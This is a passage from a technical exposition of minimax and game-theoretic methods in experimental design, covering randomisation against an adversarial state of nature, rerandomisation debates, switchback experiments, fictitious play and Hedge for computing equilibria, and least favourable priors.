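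2. Let the adversary toss a fair coin for each person and set both of that person's outcomes to 0 or both to 1. The treatment then has no effect, and each observed outcome has variance ¼ under any assignment. The expected squared error is at least ¼ × 4/n = 1/n for every design.
3. Let the experimenter toss a fair coin for each person to decide on the treatment. She subtracts ½ from each outcome, adds up the results for the treated people, subtracts those for the untreated and multiplies by 2/n. Her estimate is correct on average, and each person adds at most 1/n² to its variance, so her expected squared error is at most 1/n.

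The two strategies form an equilibrium pair with value 1/n. Complete randomisation makes people's assignments slightly negatively correlated. The adversary can exploit this by setting half of the outcomes to 0 and half to 1, which raises the squared error to 1/(n − 1). The table gives worst-case squared errors when outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

| Design | n = 4 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed split, random labels | 1 | 1 |
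| Pairs, one of each pair treated at random | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Complete randomisation | 0.333 | 0.0101 |
| A separate coin toss for each person | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Separate coin tosses do better only with Hull's estimator. If an adversary can raise everybody's outcomes without limit, a small accidental difference in group size ruins the estimate. Known limits on the outcomes prevent this because they fix the midpoint that the estimator subtracts. The gain over complete randomisation is negligible in large experiments. The factor of two for pairs matters more, but Hull cautions that the worst case is too pessimistic when the experimenter has good reason to think that paired people are alike.

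*Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) solves the problem when the experimenter may use any estimator, as Hull did independently. Tossing a separate coin to assign each person remains optimal. For yes-or-no outcomes, the adversary decides whom the treatment helps, harms or leaves unaffected, then tosses a coin for each unaffected person to set both of their outcomes to 0 or both to 1. Suppose the experimenter records each treated person's outcome as it is and swaps 0 and 1 for each untreated person. Each helped person then gives a 1, each harmed person a 0 and each unaffected person a fair coin toss, whoever gets the treatment. All designs are therefore equally informative against this strategy. The remaining game is over estimators, and a finite minimax theorem solves it.

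The optimal estimate is pulled towards zero. Only unaffected people add noise, so effects near zero are the hardest to estimate, and the experimenter can lower the worst-case error by accepting a small bias for effects further from zero. Sudijono and colleagues show that the optimal procedure's worst-case error is about 1/n − 1.617/n^(4/3) for large n. With 100 people, complete randomisation with the difference in averages has a worst-case error about 40 per cent above the optimum. It is still a reasonable choice, because no other procedure does at least as well for every set of outcomes and better for some.

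Randomisation helps only in choosing who gets the treatment. Kandiros and colleagues prove that an experimenter who also randomises her estimate can replace it with its average and do no worse, whatever the outcomes. Their result also covers experiments on networks.

### Using what the experimenter knows

An experimenter who knows something about the people can choose a smaller M. Suppose the four people are an older woman, an older man, a younger woman and a younger man, and outcomes may depend on age, on sex and on the combination of the two. Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the sizes of these three influences, so that, up to a constant,

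μ = c₁(1, 1, −1, −1) + c₂(1, −1, 1, −1) + c₃(1, −1, −1, 1).

She expects age to matter most, and assumes (c₁/2)² + c₂² + (2c₃)² is at most 1. Age alone can then have an influence of up to 2, sex up to 1 and their combination up to ½.

| Split | Loss | Largest loss | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older against younger | 16c₁² | 64 | 1/21 |
| Women against men | 16c₂² | 16 | 4/21 |
| Older woman and younger man against the other two | 16c₃² | 4 | 16/21 |

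If she always uses the last split, her worst-case loss is 4. With the probabilities in the table, her loss is 64/21 × ((c₁/2)² + c₂² + (2c₃)²), which is at most 64/21 ≈ 3.05. The adversary can force this maximum by using an outlier again. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ all equal √(4/21) ≈ 0.44, the older woman stands out from the other three, and every split has a loss of 64/21. Complete randomisation has a worst-case loss of 64/3 ≈ 21.3, seven times the worst-case loss with the table's probabilities.

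So the optimal design is close to the most balanced split but doesn't always use it. It even compares older people with younger ones in 1 draw out of 21. If it never did, the probabilities of the other splits would have to rise, and the adversary could exploit that.

Kallus has a general formula. The loss of a design depends only on how often each pair of people ends up in the same group. Let Qᵢⱼ be twice the probability that persons i and j share a group, minus 1. Then

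L(p, μ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ μᵢ μⱼ.

The experimenter describes what she assumes about the people with a matrix K that has no negative eigenvalue, in which Kᵢⱼ is large when she expects persons i and j to have similar outcomes. M contains the vectors μ = K^(1/2)u, where K^(1/2) is the matrix square root of K and the squared length of u is at most C. Substituting this into the loss gives uᵀK^(1/2)QK^(1/2)u. Over all u of length 1, the maximum of such an expression is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the middle, so the worst-case loss is

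C × λ_max(K^(1/2) Q K^(1/2)).

In the example, the three eigenvalues are 64, 16 and 4, each multiplied by the probability of its split. The optimal probabilities make these three products equal.

Kallus calls the design that minimises this number the mixed-strategy optimal design. If reordering the subjects leaves K unchanged, this design is complete randomisation. If K has rank one, meaning that the experimenter knows μ up to a scale factor, it is the single split that balances μ best. She can also start with a rank-one K based on a guess of μ and add a multiple of the identity matrix. The larger the multiple, the closer the optimal design is to complete randomisation.

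K can be computed from measurements such as age and blood pressure using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two people are. Using a linear kernel corresponds to assuming that expected outcomes are a weighted sum of the measurements, and using a Gaussian kernel corresponds to assuming only that they change smoothly with the measurements. Several familiar designs are the best pure strategy (the best single split) for some M.

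| Assumption about expected outcomes | Best single split |
|---|---|
| People with different measurements can differ by any amount up to a limit | Blocking: balance each group of people with identical measurements |
| People with similar measurements have similar outcomes | Matched pairs |
| Outcomes are a weighted sum of the measurements | The most similar group averages |

Kallus tested such designs by drawing samples from the records of 442 diabetes patients and simulating trials with a constant treatment effect. In larger samples, splits chosen with linear or quadratic kernels gave estimates with about 35 per cent of the variance under complete randomisation when he used all ten measurements, and about 40 per cent when he used the best four. Redrawing until the groups looked balanced did worse with all ten measurements, at about 60 per cent, than with the best four, at about 53 per cent.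 Balancing can't remove variation in outcomes that the measurements don't predict.

### Approximating the optimal design

The optimal design is hard to compute. Even with one measurement per person, finding it means dividing a list of numbers into two halves of equal size whose totals are as close as possible, which is NP-hard. For 100 people, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible splits. By Carathéodory's theorem, some optimal design randomises over at most n(n − 1) = 9,900 of them, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

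Kallus brackets the answer with two semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over matrices without negative eigenvalues and are much easier to solve.

- One program allows Q to be any such matrix with 1s on the diagonal and rows that add up to 0. Every design has a Q like this, but some of these matrices belong to no design, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the best worst-case loss. To turn the solution into a design, the experimenter draws a random Gaussian vector with covariance Q and treats the people whose entries are above the median.
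- The other program starts from a list of well-balanced splits and finds the best probabilities for them. It always produces a real design, so its minimum is an upper bound.

If the two bounds are close, the experimenter knows that her design is nearly optimal.

### Student's objection and the dispute over rerandomisation

William Gosset, who published as "Student", objected to complete randomisation in 1938. If a random draw put most of the fertile plots in the treated group, he thought it would be "pedantic" to go ahead with an arrangement that the experimenter already knew was likely to mislead her. His remedy was to draw again (Kapelner, Krieger and colleagues, 2019, *Optimal Rerandomization Designs via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments*).

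Kallus replies that the opposite imbalance was equally likely, so the problem is variance, not bias. An experimenter who recognises a draw as misleading must also have some idea of how outcomes depend on fertility. She should use that idea to choose M before she draws, and the optimal design will then make such draws rare.

In the four-person example, if she redraws whenever the draw puts older people against younger ones, she ends up with the other two splits in proportions of 1 to 4. Her worst-case loss is then 3.2, compared with 3.05 if she keeps every draw. But 3.05 is an average over draws. Once she has drawn the split by age, she can lose as much as 64, and the average no longer limits her loss. The guarantee is sound for an experimenter who has to commit to a procedure, but Student was asking about one who has already seen the draw. Savage and other Bayesians would go further and not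 randomise at all.

*Rerandomization to Improve Covariate Balance in Experiments* (Morgan and Rubin, 2012) turned Student's remedy into a procedure. Before the experiment, the experimenter decides the largest difference between the groups' average measurements that she will accept. She then draws completely random assignments until one meets the limit. Because she fixes the rule in advance, the procedure is itself a design. Kallus credits it with replacing a haphazard practice in which researchers pressed "Recalculate" in a spreadsheet until they liked the groups.

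Johansson, Rubin and Schultzberg (2021), in *On optimal rerandomization designs*, objected to keeping only the most balanced assignments, which they took to be Kallus's proposal. Their concern was inference. Fisher's randomisation test asks how often the design would have produced a difference as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect on anyone. If the design keeps only one split of people into two groups and randomises which group is treated, there are only two possible assignments, and they give differences of the same size. The p-value is therefore always 1, and the test can never detect an effect. They argued that other methods of inference typically rely on people having been sampled at random, which usually didn't happen.

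Kallus answered that the minimax design is the mixed one, which generally uses several splits, and that he had offered the single split only as an approximation. The confusion is understandable, since in his earlier paper he praised the practical appeal of single splits and used them in his simulations of statistical power, with a bootstrap test in place of Fisher's.

Kallus accepted that minimising the worst-case loss doesn't ensure that the test can reach significance. For example, one can choose seven splits of eight people into equal groups so that any two people share a group in exactly three of them. Drawing one of the seven at random gives each pair the same chance of sharing a group as complete randomisation does, and therefore the same loss at every μ. But the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, compared with 1/35 under complete randomisation, which has 35 splits. Kallus therefore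 minimised the worst-case loss while capping the probability of any single assignment. For a test at the 5 per cent level, the cap is 2.5 per cent, so the design must use at least 40 assignments.

He also argued that with two or more measurements, rerandomisation is generally not minimax at any tolerance, because it makes all acceptable assignments equally likely, whereas the optimal design gives better-balanced ones a higher probability. In the four-person example, accepting all three splits gives a worst-case loss of 21.3, accepting the two best gives 8 and accepting only the best gives 4, so no tolerance achieves the optimal design's 3.05. Exceptions include cases where one split balances all the measurements exactly. If the tolerance is very strict, the experimenter may have to draw a huge number of assignments to find an acceptable one. *Asymptotic Theory of the Best-Choice Rerandomization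 using the Mahalanobis Distance* (2023) studies a variant that avoids this problem by having her draw a fixed number of assignments and keep the best.

Kapelner and colleagues think the worst case is the wrong criterion here and call it "punitively conservative", because it makes complete randomisation optimal by allowing for unobserved influences that line up perfectly with one split. Averaging over the unobserved influences instead makes a single deterministic assignment optimal. As a compromise, they choose the tolerance that minimises, for example, the 95th percentile of the squared error over possible unobserved influences. Nordin (2020) likewise found that restricting the assignments too much can raise the risk of a large error, and proposed a measure for detecting such designs.

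Both sides recommend restricted randomisation but disagree about how to choose the restriction. The quality of the minimax answer depends on how well M is chosen.

### Random choice of where to measure

Randomisation can also help an experimenter decide which conditions to test. In *Minimax-efficient random experimental design strategies with application to model-robust design for prediction*, Waite and Woods (2020) consider an experimenter who fits a linear model and uses it to predict outcomes over a range of conditions, although the true relationship may deviate from the model. The only constraint on the deviation is a bound on the integral of its square.

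Suppose she tests fixed doses between 0 and 1, and one of them is 0.3. The adversary can add a spike to the true curve around 0.3, with height h and width 1/h². The integral of its square is 1 for any h, so he can distort her reading at 0.3 as much as he likes. If she instead draws the dose uniformly from the whole range, he doesn't know where to put the spike, and the average squared distortion of her reading equals that integral, which is 1.

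Waite and Woods prove that the expected loss is bounded for their random designs but unbounded for existing deterministic designs with a finite number of runs. These deterministic designs can therefore be worse by any factor, whereas in Kallus's game a fixed split has up to n − 1 times the loss of the optimal design.

### Switchback experiments

Sometimes there is only one unit to treat. If a ride-hailing company tests a new pricing algorithm on some of the drivers in a city, the algorithm also affects the other drivers. The company can instead run a switchback experiment, switching the whole city between the old and new algorithms over time. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, treat the choice of switching times as a game against an adversary who sets the outcomes.

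Each treatment affects outcomes for m further periods. An outcome is therefore informative only if the city has had the same algorithm in that period and the m periods before it. The experimenter chooses the periods in which she tosses a coin, and the city keeps the resulting algorithm until the next toss. She divides each informative outcome by the probability that the city would have that algorithm throughout those m + 1 periods. To get her estimate, she subtracts the total for the old algorithm from the total for the new one and divides the difference by the number of periods after the first m. The adversary can choose any outcomes between −B and B.

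Setting all outcomes to B is a dominating strategy for the adversary, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy against every design. Setting them all to −B does equally well. He therefore gains nothing from randomising or from learning the design before he chooses, so the max-min and min-max values are equal even if neither player can mix strategies. The experimenter can assume that all outcomes equal B and solve an ordinary minimisation problem.

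Bojinov and colleagues prove that the coins should be fair. The timing of the tosses is a compromise, because tossing more often gives more independent comparisons but fewer informative outcomes. We can calculate the worst-case squared error for 12 periods and m = 2.

| Periods with a coin toss | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 B² |
| 1 and 7 | 2.88 B² |
| 1, 5, 7 and 9 | 2.56 B² |
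| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 | 2.88 B² |
| Every period | 3.68 B² |

Tossing in periods 1, 5, 7 and 9 is optimal. In general, when the number of periods is a multiple of m and at least 4m, the experimenter should toss once every m periods, except that the first and last stretches are 2m periods long. If a price change affects a city for two hours, she should toss about once every two hours, whether she records outcomes every hour or every half hour. She doesn't need to know B, because it multiplies the error of every design by the same factor. She needs a value for m, but Bojinov and colleagues found that getting it wrong increases the variance only slightly, and they describe a way to estimate m from a series of experiments.

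## How are equilibria found and checked by computation?

A little algebra solves a game with two experiments and two models. Larger games need a computer, and the experimenter has to know whether its answer is right. She can check any pair of strategies (p, q) by computing the ceiling that q sets and the guarantee that p gives:

Gap(p, q) = maxᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼqⱼ − minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ.

This is the Nash gap from an earlier section, also called the duality gap in optimisation. The value of the game lies between the two terms, so p guarantees at least the value minus the gap. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) uses the formula to measure progress, because the gap is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. The check takes one pass through the table and, as with an exact equilibrium pair, doesn't depend on how she found the strategies.

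A large gap doesn't show which player's strategy is far from optimal. For example, if the experimenter plays A with probability ¼, which is optimal, and the adversary always plays model 1, the gap is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, all of it due to the adversary's strategy.

### Two linear programs

A finite game is a pair of linear programs, problems that ask for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. In the game with experiments A and B, the experimenter looks for probabilities p_A and p_B and the largest number v such that

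- 3p_A + p_B ≥ v (model 1),
- 2p_B ≥ v (model 2).

The adversary looks for probabilities q₁ and q₂ and the smallest number w such that

- 3q₁ ≤ w (experiment A),
- q₁ + 2q₂ ≤ w (experiment B).

Any v she can reach is a value she can guarantee, and any w he can reach is an upper bound on v. The two programs are duals of each other, so their best values are equal, as von Neumann's theorem states. A solver that finds her strategy also finds his, because his strategy gives the weights that combine her constraints into a proof that v can go no higher. Here the weights are ½ and ½, as in the elimination proof of the theorem.

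If the adversary has infinitely many states, the experimenter's program has infinitely many constraints. She can start with a short list of states, solve the program, find the adversary's best response to her solution, add it to the list, and repeat. The table shows this procedure for three Gaussian arms with means 1, 0 and 0. Each round adds two states, one in which arm 2 ties with arm 1 and one in which arm 3 does.

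| Common mean of the tied arms in the new states | Allocation | Guarantee | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | (0.455, 0.273, 0.273) | 0.0852 | 0.0909 |

The true value is 0.0858. The solution of each program gives an upper bound on this value because the adversary could use only the states on the list.

### Fictitious play

Some games are too large to write down as a linear program but have best responses that are easy to compute. In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play for solving games. In each round, a player chooses a best response to the mixed strategy that plays each of the opponent's past choices with its observed frequency.

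In the version Julia Robinson analysed in 1951, the players take turns. Suppose the experimenter starts with A, and ties go to A and to model 1.

| Round | Experiment | Model | Guarantee of her record | Ceiling of his record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 1.333 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
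| 6 | B | 1 | 1.333 | 1.5 | 0.167 |
| 7 | A | 2 | 1.429 | 1.571 | 0.143 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

By the start of round 5, the adversary has played model 1 once and model 2 three times. Against those four plays, A would have earned 3 in total and B would have earned 7, so the experimenter runs B. She has now run A once and B four times, which would earn 7 in total against model 1 and 8 against model 2, so the adversary plays model 1.

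After eight rounds, the records match the equilibrium strategies exactly, which is possible because the probabilities are simple fractions. But in round 9 she returns to A because of the tie, and the gap rises to 0.222. It therefore helps to keep the best strategy found so far on each side. Her record from round 4 and his from round 6 already have a gap of zero.

The order of moves also affects how quickly the gap shrinks. If both players reply simultaneously, starting from A and model 1, the gap is still 0.625 after eight rounds.

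### How slow fictitious play can be

Robinson proved that the gap converges to zero in every finite zero-sum game. Her argument gives a bound of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds when the players have m and n pure strategies. If each player has ten, the exponent is −1/18, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds.

Fictitious play seemed to converge much faster in practice, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Rock-paper-scissors shows where that rate comes from. When both players move at once, they repeat each move in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, because a longer record of past moves takes longer to change the best response. The payoffs that Wang (2025) derives for this game in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* give a gap of 0.044 after 900 rounds and 0.0044 after 90,000.

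Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture in 2014, but their example relied on ties being broken adversarially. Wang refuted the weaker form with a 10-by-10 game that has no ties after the first round, where the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play moves between the copies, and play in each one undoes progress made in the others.

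Abernethy and colleagues then showed that no single exponent bounds the convergence rate for all finite games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 choices per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With 76 choices each, for example, the rate is t^(−1/8). The proof has been checked in Lean. It is not known whether convergence can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows in games without malicious tie-breaking.

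When a game has several equilibria, the players' records of past play may keep moving among them and never converge, even as the gap goes to zero. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples in which no tie-breaking rule prevents this. This movement doesn't lower the experimenter's guarantee.

### Learners with vanishing regret

Faster methods change how a player reacts to the record. Let pₜ and qₜ be the strategies in round t. The experimenter's regret R after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single experiment in hindsight, minus the total she received. The adversary's regret R′ is the total payoff he conceded, minus the total under his best single model. (This is regret over rounds of play, not the regret of a treatment choice.)

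When we add the two regrets, the payoffs actually received cancel. The best experiment's total is T times the ceiling set by his average strategy q̄, and the best model's total is T times the guarantee of her average strategy p̄. Therefore

Gap(p̄, q̄) = (R + R′)/T.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) has a chapter on the connection between regret and equilibrium. If both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, their average strategies approach equilibrium, and the regrets bound the remaining distance.

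Hedge is one learner with this property. It gives each experiment a weight of exp(η × its total payoff so far), where η is a small positive number, and plays each experiment with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose there are K experiments and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

1. The weights add up to K at the start.
2. In each round, by Hoeffding's inequality, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(η × the payoff received + η²/8).
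3. At the end, the sum is at least the weight of the best experiment, exp(η × its total payoff).
4. Taking logarithms gives R ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8. With η = √(8 ln K / T), this is √(T ln K / 2).

The bound holds whatever the opponent does, and its proof doesn't use the minimax theorem. It can therefore prove the theorem. Let the experimenter use Hedge, and let the adversary choose a best response to pₜ in every round, so that his regret is at most zero. Then

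maximin value ≥ guarantee of p̄ ≥ ceiling of q̄ − √(ln K / (2T)) ≥ minimax value − √(ln K / (2T)).

As T grows, the last term goes to zero, so the maximin value is at least the minimax value. It is also at most the minimax value by the max-min inequality, so the two are equal.

The experimenter can use the same argument to work out how long to run the computation. With two experiments and payoffs between 0 and 3, 312 rounds bring the gap to 0.1 or less, however many rival models there are. With ten experiments, 1,037 rounds are enough.

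Fictitious play has no such bound against an arbitrary opponent, because its choices are predictable. An adversary who can predict each experiment, like the one who sees the draw, can hold the experimenter to at most 1 per round. Her best fixed experiment would have earned at least 1.5 per round, so her regret is at least ½ per round. Hedge avoids this by spreading its probability smoothly across experiments.

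Slivkins extends the proof to infinite sets of strategies when each player has a learner with vanishing average regret. The larger-integer game has a strict gap, so by symmetry neither player has such a learner.

### Solving the game while sampling

So far, the payoffs have been known. But in an experiment to find the best arm, they depend on the true state θ, which the experimenter is trying to learn. Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, Track-and-Stop, re-solves the game for the latest estimate of θ before each measurement. It also requires measuring every arm now and then, in case the estimate is wrong.

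The algorithm in *Non-Asymptotic Pure Exploration by Solving Games* (Degenne, Koolen and Ménard, 2019) instead plays one round of the game per measurement. Each step has five parts.

1. Estimate the state from the data and note which answer is correct for it.
2. Find the alternative with the least total evidence against it. If that evidence exceeds a threshold of about ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed error probability, stop and give the answer.
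3. Otherwise, let a self-tuning version of Hedge propose an allocation, and let the adversary reply with the closest alternative.
4. Tell the learner the payoff of each arm, using the most favourable value that the data still allow. An arm with few measurements has a wide range of plausible means, so it looks promising and attracts measurements without any forced exploration.
5. Measure the arm that lags furthest behind its proposed share.

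The allocation of all measurements so far matches the learner's average strategy, up to rounding, so the experimenter needs only convergence on average. The regrets directly affect the expected number of measurements, which is at most ln(1/δ)/v plus a term that grows roughly as the square root of the number of measurements, where v is the value of the game. Degenne and colleagues present this as the first bound for a fixed δ that covers any such question. Earlier guarantees held only as δ approached zero. Each step requires computing one best response rather than solving the full game.

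The adversary can instead learn while the experimenter best-responds. She then chooses one arm at a time and doesn't need step 5, but the adversary's problem becomes harder because his set of alternatives is not convex and he has to play distributions over it. One version needs t best-response computations at step t.

In simulations with δ = 0.1, Track-and-Stop was the fastest on a best-arm problem. It did badly when testing whether the lower of two means, 0.5 and 0.6, is below 0.6. Only the first arm can settle this, and Track-and-Stop wasted many measurements on the second. It was still uncompetitive at δ = 10⁻²⁰, although in theory it is optimal as δ approaches 0. A variant that solves the game for the most favourable plausible state did best on this second problem and came close to Track-and-Stop on the first, but it requires the most computation.

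### Frank–Wolfe self-play

Liu and colleagues wanted a rule with no learning rate to tune. They started from the Frank–Wolfe method, which maximises a concave function over the simplex by moving a little towards the corner with the largest partial derivative. Each corner is a single arm, so each step is one measurement.

Let D(p, x) be the evidence that allocation p gives against the closest state in which arm x catches up with the best arm. The experimenter chooses p to maximise the smallest D(p, x) over x. The minimum of several functions has a kink wherever two of them tie for smallest, and in the best-arm game the optimum lies on such a kink.

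For true means of 1, 0 and 0, the plain method goes wrong in a simple way. It picks one x with the smallest D(p, x) and looks only at that function, whose derivatives are

- pₓ²/(2(p₁ + pₓ)²) for arm 1,
- p₁²/(2(p₁ + pₓ)²) for arm x.

Of the two arms, the one with the smaller share has the larger derivative, so the method evens out the shares and ends at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) instead of (0.414, 0.293, 0.293).

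A randomised adversary replaces the minimum with a weighted average, Σₓ μₓD(p, x), where μₓ is the adversary's probability of choosing x. The average has no kinks as long as every arm has some measurements. When measurements are split equally and the adversary mixes evenly, the derivative is ⅛ for arm 1 and 1/16 for each other arm, so the next measurement goes to arm 1 and the allocation moves towards the optimum.

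After n rounds, both players update at once:

- μ becomes (nμ + eₓ)/(n + 1), where x has the smallest D(p, x);
- p becomes (np + eᵢ)/(n + 1), where i has the largest Σₓ μₓ KL(θᵢ, ϑₓ,ᵢ).

Here eₓ and eᵢ each put all their weight on a single choice, and ϑₓ is the closest state in which arm x catches up. The experimenter measures the arm that gives the most evidence, on average, against the alternatives in the adversary's record. If the payoff is bilinear, this rule is fictitious play.

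The method also produces bounds for checking its result. The largest average evidence is an upper bound on the value, and the smallest D(p, x) is a lower bound. In their proof, Liu and colleagues show that the gap between these bounds shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) in an idealised continuous-time version, and that the actual steps follow the idealised path more and more closely.

They prove that the payoff converges to the value of the game for best-arm identification, both with separate arms and in Gaussian linear bandits, but they don't prove a rate. Steps of size 1/(n + 1) add up to about ln n, so a continuous-time rate of e^(−t) would correspond to 1/n, but the proof doesn't extend that rate to the discrete steps. The rule also assumes that θ is known. For real experiments they replace θ with a draw from the posterior, and they have tested that version only in simulations.

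In the earlier linear-bandit example, where arm 3 measures the first parameter multiplied by −2, the rule finds the optimal allocation (0, ⅔, ⅓), which ignores the best arm. The adversary's record soon concentrates on arm 2, always the closest rival. The experimenter then compares derivatives proportional to

p₂² for arm 1, (p₁ + 4p₃)² for arm 2, and 4p₂² for arm 3.

Arm 3's is always four times arm 1's, so she stops measuring arm 1 and its share falls to zero. The other two are equal when 4p₃ = 2p₂, so p₂ = ⅔ and p₃ = ⅓.

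Top-two sampling, a popular rule that compares the apparent best arm with a challenger, samples arm 1 too often. Manually setting arm 1's share to zero doesn't help, because the rule then measures only arm 2, which gives no evidence when the adversary can change the first parameter without being detected.

### Treatment rules with the smallest worst-case regret

An experimenter who has tried two treatments on N₁ and N₂ patients needs a rule for choosing between them based on the results. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* computes rules whose worst-case regret from the treatment choice is nearly as small as possible.

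With 300 patients per treatment, there are about 10^13,637 rules to mix over, even after symmetry has removed most of them. That is too many for a linear program to list, but the best response to the adversary's mixture of recovery rates is easy to compute. For each of the 301 × 301 = 90,601 possible results, Bayes' rule gives the treatment with the higher expected recovery rate. A search over a grid of recovery rates in steps of 0.001 gives the adversary's best response.

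The rule had a worst-case regret of 0.006939 on the grid after 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer. The exact optimum, from a formula for equal samples, is 0.006940. The computed figure is slightly lower because the grid restricts the adversary.

In fictitious play with Robinson's weights, the nth reply enters the record with weight 1/n. A weight of (5 + n)^(−0.7), which favours recent replies, worked better. With 200 patients per treatment, the worst-case regret after 2,000 rounds was 0.008504 with this weight and 0.008626 with Robinson's, against an optimum of 0.008501.

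When the samples are unequal, no general formula exists, so the certificate is used instead. Each round gives an upper bound, which is the worst-case regret of the current rule, and a lower bound, which is the smallest average regret any rule can achieve against the adversary's past choices.

| Patients on each treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.032726 | 0.032727 |
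| 10 and 110 | 0.027501 | 0.027579 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.010311 | 0.010402 |

These upper bounds hold for an adversary restricted to the grid. Between grid points the regret could be slightly higher, but it changes continuously with the recovery rates, and how fast it can change doesn't depend on the rule. Refining the grid therefore shrinks the difference toward zero. It does not have this effect in Sion and Wolfe's game, whose payoff is discontinuous.

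A Hedge-type method has a better worst-case guarantee than fictitious play, but here it would need to store a probability for each of about a million grid points. Its theorem guarantees the accuracy that fictitious play reached in 2,000 rounds only after 3.4 billion rounds. After those 2,000 rounds of fictitious play, the adversary's record contained only about 100 states, so each application of Bayes' rule took little computation.

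The method can also use prior knowledge about the recovery rates. Suppose the experimenter knows that the second recovery rate is between 0.9 and 1.2 times the first, and has five patients on each treatment. Choosing the treatment with more recoveries, and the second in a tie, has a worst-case regret of 0.059. The computed rule lowers this to 0.036. It differs only in how it breaks ties. It always chooses the second treatment when nobody recovers, and chooses it about 53 per cent of the time when everybody does.

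## What does an equilibrium tell an experimenter who faces no real opponent?

An equilibrium design's guarantee holds even without a real opponent, as in a clinical trial, because it covers every state the adversary could have chosen. The true state is one of them if the experimenter has drawn up the set of states well. The adversary's mixed strategy is harder to interpret because nobody is playing it.

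### The least favourable prior

In an earlier example, the expected outcomes of four people follow one of three lists, and the experimenter can split the people into pairs in three ways. Each split has a loss of 16 if the list with the same number is true and 0 otherwise. The adversary's equilibrium strategy is to draw a list at random.

We can read this strategy as a prior over the states of the world. The Bayes risk of a prior is the smallest average loss that any design achieves under it. If the lists are equally likely, it is 16/3, or about 5.33. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, split 3 has an average loss of only 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and the Bayes risk is 3.2. No prior has a larger Bayes risk than the equal one, which makes it the least favourable prior. When the gap is zero, we have the equality that Wald wanted from a minimax theorem:

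smallest worst-case loss of any design = largest Bayes risk of any prior.

An experimenter with no prior can therefore guarantee the loss that a Bayesian would expect under the least favourable prior. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the equality can fail if she cannot randomise. In the example, the left side rises to 16 if she has to use a single split.

The least favourable prior is calculated from the details of the problem and, despite its name, does not describe a pessimist's beliefs. Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate a recovery rate θ from n patients under squared-error loss. By the test described earlier, if a Bayes rule has the same expected loss in every state, its prior is least favourable. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) uses this fact to estimate gene frequencies.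 With 100 patients, of whom x recover, such a rule reports (x + 5)/110, and its expected squared error is 0.00207 whatever θ is. Its prior is a bell-shaped curve around ½ with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation of the least favourable prior is 0.05, although planning a larger trial would not change her beliefs about the drug.

A problem can also have more than one least favourable prior. The average of two least favourable priors is itself least favourable, because the experimenter has to use a single design against both. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses this to show that, in a problem about when to stop collecting data, a least favourable prior can be symmetric around a treatment effect of zero.

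*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* uses an example from the economist Jörg Stoye to show how odd these priors can look once the data are in. An experimenter assigns each of 1,100 patients to one of two treatments by tossing a coin. The rule with the smallest worst-case regret picks the treatment with the larger number of successes minus failures. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. The differences are 100 and 98, so the rule picks the old treatment. This rule is a best response to every least favourable prior, but all of these priors put their whole probability on states in which the recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, while the observed rates differ by 44 points.

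A fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule chose the old treatment in a noticeable share of trials where a conventional test favoured the new one, especially when recovery rates were close to 0 or 1. The equilibrium gives the experimenter a procedure and a guarantee, but she shouldn't treat the adversary's prior as a reasonable opinion about the drug.

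### The Bayesian argument against randomising

Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, argues that an experimenter with a prior has no need of a coin.

1. The coin carries no information about the state, and the loss depends on the state and the assignment but not on how she chose the assignment.
2. In any state, the expected loss of a randomised design is therefore a weighted average of the losses of the assignments it might produce.
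3. She ranks designs by their average loss under one fixed prior. The average loss of a randomised design is then a weighted average of the average losses of its assignments.
4. A weighted average is never smaller than its smallest term.

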